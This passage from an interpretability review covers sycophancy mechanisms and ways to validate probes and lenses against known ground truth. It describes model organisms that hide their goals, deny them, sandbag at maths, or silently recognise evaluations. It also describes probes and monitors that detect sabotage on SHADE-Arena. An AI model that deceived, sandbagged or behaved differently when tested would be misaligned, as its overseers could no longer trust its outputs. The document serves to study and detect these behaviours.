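To settle the question, a researcher could use both prompt formats with the same model and questions, and keep only the trials where the model answers correctly in a plain run but switches to the user's wrong answer. They could then train a probe for the correct answer at every layer, using examples where it differs from the user's answer, and remove what the layers after the turning point add. If a preference for the correct answer had formed at the last token and later layers overrode it, the correct answer should return, as it partly did for Halawi and colleagues in GPT-J. If the preference had never formed there, the correct answer should not return. Copying activations from a plain run cannot distinguish these cases, because the copied activations already contain the correct answer.

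When a prompt includes an opinion on a multiple-choice question, current evidence suggests that the model's errors come from failing to look up the right answer. Chen and colleagues silenced a single opinion head in Llama-3.1-8B, which raised accuracy under pressure from a stated opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy without that pressure by at most 6 points. Silencing a head adds no information from another run, so the model still had access to the knowledge, but the opinion kept the model from using it.

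This may not hold for other kinds of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three forms and found a fairly identifiable set of attention heads behind only one, although the residual stream represented all three separately. Pandey tested agreement on matters of taste, where no answer is correct, and found that many of the same heads were involved. But the heads wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction, and silencing them had small effects that differed in sign between models.

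### Sycophancy during written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the preference time to change from token to token as well as from layer to layer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, followed it with a tuned lens in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and calculated, at every layer,

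preference = logit of the answer given without pressure − logit of the sycophantic answer

A positive value favours the model's original answer. They then sorted the examples by whether the model had been sycophantic when answering directly and when reasoning first:

| Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Preference during the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Sycophantic | Moves further towards the user's answer |
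| Sycophantic | Original | Moves from the user's answer to the original one |
| Original | Sycophantic | Moves from the original answer to the user's |
| Original | Original | Stays with the original answer |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the prompt doesn't fix the outcome in advance. The two middle rows support this less than they appear to, because their examples were selected for beginning on one side and ending on the other. The top row is more informative. The preference for the user's answer could have stayed constant in those examples, but it grew stronger as the reasoning continued. Even there, the lens may partly reflect the text itself, since later parts of the reasoning often argue for the answer that follows.

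Reasoning reduced sycophancy in most comparisons. On questions that the model had originally answered correctly, a user's wrong suggestion changed Llama's answer 50.5% of the time without reasoning and 25.1% with it. In Qwen, the rate fell from 38.3% to 8.2%, but in Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 8.1% to 17.2%. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the model usually ignored the user's suggestion in its text instead of arguing against it, so someone reading only the text could miss the change.

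The source of the suggestion also mattered. When Qwen answered without reasoning, attributing the wrong answer to an authority, such as a Stanford professor, raised its rate from 38.3% to 83.9%. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that a user's own claim to expertise changed sycophancy by at most 4.4%, and concluded from overlapping clusters of activations that models don't encode expertise. Both behavioural results may hold, because the studies used different wording. But overlap in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that models don't encode expertise, because a probe could still find a difference in the dimensions the plot leaves out.

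Feng and colleagues' curves don't show which parts of the reasoning cause the change. A researcher could test this by replacing one sentence, letting the model continue from there, and measuring how often the final answer changes. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looks for individual sentences with a strong causal effect on the answer. It also uses probes on the activations at the end of each sentence to predict the odds of the correct answer against the user's answer. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probes beat classifiers that read only the text by 15.2%, but in Falcon-H1R the text classifiers did better by 8.7%.

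## Checking a trace against a known answer

An intervention can show that a direction affects a model's answer, but not that the direction represents the feature it is named after or that the trace found that feature at the right layer. To check those claims, a researcher needs a case where they already know the feature and its layer.

Cases with a known answer are rare, because researchers' labels describe the input or the behaviour, while a trace is a claim about something inside the network. Suppose a trace for "the model recognises that this is a test" rises at layer 20. Researchers could label prompts by their source or by whether the model wrote "this looks like a test", but neither label contains any information about layer 20. The source label only records that a prompt came from a benchmark, and the model may have taken it for an ordinary request. The label based on the model's writing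 misses every prompt where the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

A model can recognise evaluations far more often than it mentions them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The model's answer isn't a sound label either, since the question may prompt it to consider for the first time whether it was being evaluated.

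Researchers have found five better sources of ground truth. The table lists them roughly by how much each can be used to verify about the inside of the network.

| Source | What the researcher knows | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Network built to run a program | Which component computes which variable | Small and artificial |
| Synthetic data | The value of every hidden variable in the data | Usually small, trained on artificial data |
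| Task with ordered steps | The value of each step, and which steps depend on which | Large and ordinary |
| Model organism | Which prompts set off a behaviour that researchers trained into the model | Large but retrained |
| Elicited belief | What the model answers when nothing pushes it to lie | Large and ordinary |

### Networks built to run a known program

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns short programs directly into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's, so the researcher knows which layer carries out each step.

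A two-layer program could flag any text containing the word "bomb". In layer 1, the feed-forward step writes a mark at each "bomb" token. In layer 2, attention carries the marks to the last token, and the feed-forward step turns any mark into a flag. As long as the text doesn't end in "bomb", a trace at the last token should have chance accuracy after layer 1 and perfect accuracy after layer 2. A method that finds the flag at that token after layer 1 is wrong.

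Compiled weights differ greatly from those of a trained model. InterpBench (2024) reduces this problem by training a second transformer to do the same computation with the same components. As *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains, the training aligns the new network with the compiled circuit and penalises contributions from components outside it. To align the two, training swaps activations between inputs and rewards the network when its output changes as the program predicts. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained transformers.

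Most of the recent successors extend InterpBench. The same paper added descriptions of what each component does, producing a benchmark of 84 circuits and 163 annotated components for testing whether AI agents can explain a circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) added new pairs of models and tasks because the original had too few to train a method on some networks and test it on others. The paper also reports no known established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) therefore combines InterpBench networks with tasks in GPT-2 small, for which it has only reference circuits.

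A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable on anything harder. Passing shows that the method can find a step that the network keeps separate from other steps. That result doesn't carry over directly to large models, which may spread a step over many layers and represent thousands of other features at once.

A linear probe can detect a variable at an earlier layer than the one that computes it. Suppose layer 3 of a network built from a known program adds two numbers, a and b, which have been in the residual stream since layer 1 along separate directions. A linear probe for a + b can score perfectly at layer 1, because the probe can do the addition itself. That result is correct, even though the network has not yet computed the sum. The researcher should therefore work out from the program where each variable first becomes linearly readable and compare the probe's curve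 with that layer. For an intervention, the right comparison is the layer that computes the variable.

### Synthetic data with hidden variables

Another approach is to control the data rather than the network. The researcher generates artificial text from hidden variables, trains an ordinary transformer on it, and checks whether probes can recover the variables. Jayabahu's game with a secret bit applies the same idea to larger models.

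Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, generated sentences from a random grammar with three levels of rules. A single symbol splits into two or three symbols, each of these splits in the same way, and so does each of the resulting symbols. Only the symbols from the last split appear in the sentence. Each level has eight possible symbols. The network has to predict the last token from the others, and it cannot succeed by memorising sentences, because the grammar allows about 10¹⁶ of them even if every split is into three, which gives 27 tokens.

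Because Parley knows the rules, he can calculate the best prediction a reader could make knowing only the lowest level of rules, the lowest two, or all three. A reader who knows only the lowest level can use the two preceding tokens to narrow the last token to about two of the eight symbols. Knowing each further level narrows the choice more.

When every split was three-way and the network had three layers, the layers matched the levels of rules unusually closely. After layer 1, a linear probe could predict the last token as well as anyone could knowing only the lowest level of rules. After layer 2, it predicted as well as knowing two levels allows, and after layer 3, as well as knowing all three allows.

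The layers no longer matched the steps when splits could be two-way or three-way. Mixing the two allows 1,872 tree shapes, and tokens that look like one phrase may belong to two. The best method, the inside–outside algorithm, works up from the tokens to the larger phrases, then back down to correct its earlier estimates. Three-layer networks never reached the best possible loss on this data, even when Parley made them wider and trained them for longer. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the highest-level symbol he probed became readable around the middle, and the second half gradually improved the prediction of the last token.

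The same variable from the same grammar became readable around layer 3 of one network and layer 6 of another. The data determine the variable's value but not which layer represents it. Parley took his expectations about layers from the algorithm and didn't intervene on the activations, so the match between the curves and the algorithm is suggestive but not a strict test.

The training history provides a separate check. Parley probed the networks at four points during training and found that each hidden symbol became readable at the stage where the network's loss fell to a level that required it. A probe that had learned an unrelated cue would have no obvious reason to improve at just those stages. The study therefore supports using linear probes to find hidden variables. But it also gives reason not to expect layer k of a language model to perform step k, because natural text varies in structure,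 like the data on which that pattern broke down.

### How a truth direction can form in one layer

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a case where they could explain why a direction for truth exists. Each training example had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In words, an example would be "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct; otherwise, both were random.

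A network that works out whether the first pair is true can predict the second attribute more confidently. With many possible attributes, the average saving per example, in bits, is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the examples are true. In the main experiments 99% were true (ρ = 0.99), so the saving was only about 0.08 bits, but the networks still learned to represent truth. Real text may offer a similar incentive. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both described as certainly false about twice as often as they would be if the descriptions were independent.

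In this mechanism, attention combines the attribute the network recalls for the subject with the attribute stated in the text, giving them opposite signs. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. Suppose every activation has a fixed part of length 1, and a false statement adds a mismatch of length 2 at right angles to it. The mismatch points in a different direction for each statement, so no single probe direction can detect it. Along the fixed part, true and false statements both score 1. But their total lengths are 1 and √5, and the model divides each vector by its length. The scores become 1 and about 0.45, so a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones.

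The trained one-layer network behaved as this account predicts. It memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches. On activations taken before the rescaling, the probe did no better than guessing the more common class. A trace can therefore show truth as absent or present depending on whether the researcher reads the activation before or after the rescaling.

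The position of the signal also varied. In networks with two or three layers, some training runs represented truth at the first attribute and copied it to the next subject, while others represented it only at the second position. An answer established for one run would have been wrong for another. The theory also predicted that a truth direction would form even if every training example were true, but none formed in the fully trained networks.

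Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same effects in Llama-3-8B. The correct final word of a statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to make the correct word more likely again. These results fit the idea that the model tracks whether its context is truthful. But the researchers think a real language model is unlikely to use the same mechanism as their small one. The small model shows one way a truth direction can arise, but it doesn't establish the layer where the direction arises in Llama. "Truth" here means only the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training data.

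### Tasks whose steps have a fixed order

In a large, ordinarily trained model, nobody knows which layer should compute what, but some tasks have steps that must happen in a fixed order. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 one step at a time, a model must compute 21 before 42, and 42 before 49.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested the Jacobian lens on this sum in Claude Opus 4.5, which answers it correctly. None of the three numbers appeared in the lens in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose together until they separated at around 71% of the depth, where 21 became the lens's top word. The top word changed to 42 about eight percentage points deeper, and to 49 only in the final layers.

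The order alone is weak evidence, because three numbers in random order would be in the right order one time in six. Repeating the experiment without the lens gives better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for many prompts where the first step gave another value, such as 30, and subtracted the average for prompts where it gave 21. They added this difference to the original run's activations at one layer at a time. If the model uses the first result at that layer, its answer should change from 49 to 30 × 2 + 7, or 67.

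Changing the first result flipped the answer only at around 71% of the depth. Changing the second worked at around 79%, and changing the final result worked only in the last few layers. Both methods gave the same order at about the same depths, so the bands are unlikely to come from a quirk of the lens. The boundaries are approximate because the researchers sampled 25 layers, and the first two bands are only two sampled layers apart.

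Researchers used the lens directions to test what Sonnet 4.5 does with each number. When they replaced 42 with 63, the model favoured 70 (63 + 7). When they replaced 21 with 63, the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7) rose sharply. The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, which is hard to explain if the directions merely push the model towards saying certain numbers.

The test also showed what the lens misses. Swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the directions that the lens can read. The model represented the multiplier 2 as "doubled" rather than as a number, and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70. A researcher who expected to see every term of the sum would have wrongly concluded that the model had skipped some of them.

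An ordering test comes closer to validating a layer-wise trace than any other check available in a large, ordinary model. However, the published curves cover only one sum, and safety features have no comparable rules that fix the order of steps. A model might recognise a dangerous subject, then a harmful request, and then decide to refuse, but it could also do some of these steps in parallel. Passing an arithmetic test shows that the instrument can find steps at the right depth, but it doesn't show that any particular trace of harm or deception is correct.

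### A model trained to mark tests

A model organism's responses can supply labels for a safety feature. Donnelly and colleagues trained one from Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign (§) to its response when it recognises an evaluation, but mostly doesn't mention evaluation in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labels each prompt, without anyone having to ask the model.

The first phase of training used 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The organism learned the habit, but its reasoning included long discussions of it. Donnelly and colleagues then used another model to remove these discussions and trained the organism to prefer the edited versions.

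They checked the label by changing what the model believed about its situation, either by putting a statement in the system prompt or by adding an evaluation direction to its activations. The table gives the percentage of responses with the sign.

| Prompts | No statement | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered towards "test" | Steered towards "deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
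| MMLU exam questions | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| BBH reasoning tasks | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat user conversations | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

The sign depends on more than the format of the question, since one sentence in the system prompt could almost eliminate it. But it covers only part of evaluation awareness. Without such a sentence, the sign was common on exam questions and rare on harmful requests. Across 3,176 prompts, it correlated positively with the original model's remarks about exam-like questions (rank correlation 0.42), but slightly negatively with the model's remarks about being tested for its intentions (−0.09). Safety auditors care most about whether a model recognizes that its intentions are being tested. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the sign stayed rare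 even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the sign from earlier activations with three kinds of method, all built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign means. They used ten linear probes. Four used the difference between prompts announcing an evaluation and prompts announcing ordinary use, and six were trained on the original model's reasoning, with labels from a judge model. The researchers chose the layer for each probe and token position using held-out labels from the original model, before testing on the organism.

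The second method, the Jacobian lens, used 22 ways of scoring words about evaluation and deployment, with scores averaged over layers 24 to 58. The third was an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation.

All three worked best at a token just before the model started its reasoning. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
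|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Other versions did worse. At the same token, the four probes based on announced evaluations had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and the weakest of the six probes trained on reasoning had a median of 0.477. The lens had a median of 0.531 with a word list from Anthropic. The researchers also put the oracle's questions to the original model, which lacked the oracle's special training, and got a median of 0.362. The median was 0.580 with the wording that suited that model best.

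Even the figures in the table overstate how well the methods did, because they come from whichever probe, word list or question scored best on the test itself. The researchers fixed the layers for the probes and the lens in advance, but they used the test results to choose among three depths for the oracle. The BBH results are also weak evidence, because those prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

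The steering results add a complication. The direction used for steering in the first table raised the rate of signs on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, but as a detector it had a median AUROC of only 0.485. A direction can therefore control a behaviour while being useless for predicting it. (The steering acted on several layers at once, and the detector read one.)

Despite their poor results here, the methods might still work on an ordinary model. Retraining may have moved the direction for evaluation, and the retrained model may produce the sign partly out of learned habit rather than because it recognises an evaluation. A good result would have shown that a method can predict, prompt by prompt, a behaviour that depends on evaluation cues in a 27-billion-parameter model. Even then, we wouldn't know which layer recognises the evaluation, because the sign carries no information about layers.

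A commenter on the public review of the Jacobian lens reports a smaller test on another model organism, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that follows hints without mentioning them. On held-out examples, the lens scored 0.746 and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the commenter's preset criteria required. The lens may therefore add little to reading the transcript. In a control without hints, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance. But if the scores are AUROCs, chance is 0.5, and the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies entirely above it, so the lens may have picked up something about the questions themselves. This is one person's forum report, but few published studies set a margin before testing.

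### Statements that contradict an elicited belief

To label a lie, a researcher needs to know what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search.
- The model says it when a pressure to say otherwise is removed.
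- The model could only have done well in its training by learning it.

They trained their probes almost entirely on the first kind, using 163,016 transcripts in which the label follows from the text. They then tested whether the probes could detect lies of the other two kinds, where the same statement may be a lie from one model but not from another.

For the second kind, the researchers asked a model an MMLU question ten times and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint, presented as an answer key, pointing to a different option. They sampled up to 16 responses per question to find one where the model kept its answer and one where it switched, which left between 197 and 601 questions per model. They removed the reasoning from the responses and discarded any response that mentioned the key. Finally, they asked whether the model would have given the same answer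 without the key, and measured how much the probe's score differed between the replies "Yes" and "No".

For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the most flexible probe was close to perfect. So was self-report, a simpler method that involves asking the model the same question and comparing the probabilities of the two replies. The test therefore confirms that the probe works on these models, but doesn't show that it finds anything self-report would miss. The probe did better than self-report on a few of the other models tested.

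Ten identical answers are good evidence that the model's answer is settled, but they don't prove it. A model that picks the same option 90% of the time would pass the filter about 35% of the time, and one that picks it 70% of the time would pass about 3%. The model may also treat the answer key as reliable and change its belief, in which case its new answer isn't a lie. The follow-up question partly avoids this problem, because claiming that the key made no difference would be false either way.

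Hollinsworth and colleagues also used 90 political questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four kinds of probe they tested had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The label is weaker here because a judge model decided only whether the answer was false, not whether the tested model believed it was false. The test also left out answers that the judge was unsure about, which makes the two classes easier to separate.

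The third kind of evidence came from eight model organisms, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the model didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last, which had learned to underperform at mathematics. Self-report did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908.

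The researchers suggest that the mathematics organism may not believe it has the goal, and that the probe was therefore right. As evidence, they cite an activation oracle and the probe's improvement to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They may be correct, but this reasoning weakens the test, because the label can't serve as ground truth if a low score can mean either that the probe failed or that the label was wrong. Verifying each organism's beliefs before running the probe would have been more convincing.

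A model's beliefs can depend heavily on context. Another model organism steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. For business customers, the probe separated the model's false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When a free user asked about the same goal, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, so an auditor who tested only the free version would have found almost nothing.

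Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a probe for deception can miss a model that believes its own justification for doing harm.

Elicited beliefs come closer than the other sources to what monitoring requires, because some of the tests use ordinary models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But these tests check whether a detector works, not whether a trace is correct. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes combine six layers between 30% and 90% of the depth, so even a perfect score would not show where the model represents the lie.

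On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks where some agents secretly pursue a second goal, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one probe's detection rate for sabotage steps by the largest Qwen model was at least 25 percentage points higher than a text monitor's. The researchers set each threshold using the honest steps in the test itself. The comparison is fair because they did this for both probes and text monitors, but a monitor in real use needs a threshold set beforehand, so it may raise more false alarms than expected.

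### A protocol for validation

These studies suggest a procedure in which the researcher makes every choice before seeing the test labels:

1. **State the claim.** Name the feature, the token, and the layer or range of layers, and say what result would count against the claim. "Readable by layer 20" and "computed at layer 20" need different tests.
2. **Test the instrument.** Run the whole method on a built network, or on a task with ordered steps in the same model. If it puts 42 before 21, there is no point in applying it to deception.
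3. **Freeze the method.** Choose the layer, token, direction and threshold on separate data, and record them. Record also which end of the scale means "deceptive", any word list, and the wording of any follow-up question. On the smallest model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, changing the question shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33.
4. **Check the labels.** Before running the probe, show that the organism's behaviour responds to the feature, or that the elicited answer is stable. Drop doubtful cases at this stage, not after seeing which ones the probe gets wrong.
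5. **Set a margin over simple methods.** Compare the probe with a word-count classifier, the first word of the prompt and the model's own answer when asked. Decide in advance how much better the probe has to be.
6. **Run the test once.** Report every version that was tried, not only the best. Include examples without the hidden property, on which the method should score at chance.
7. **Measure false alarms at the frozen threshold.** Even if 300 independent honest runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.
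8. **Test the layer separately.** If the claim is about where the model uses a feature, intervene at the chosen layer and at several layers before and after it. The effect should appear where the trace predicts and be weaker elsewhere.

If the method fails, the researcher can change it and test it again, but only on new examples, because any examples that influenced the choice of layer or threshold have become training data.
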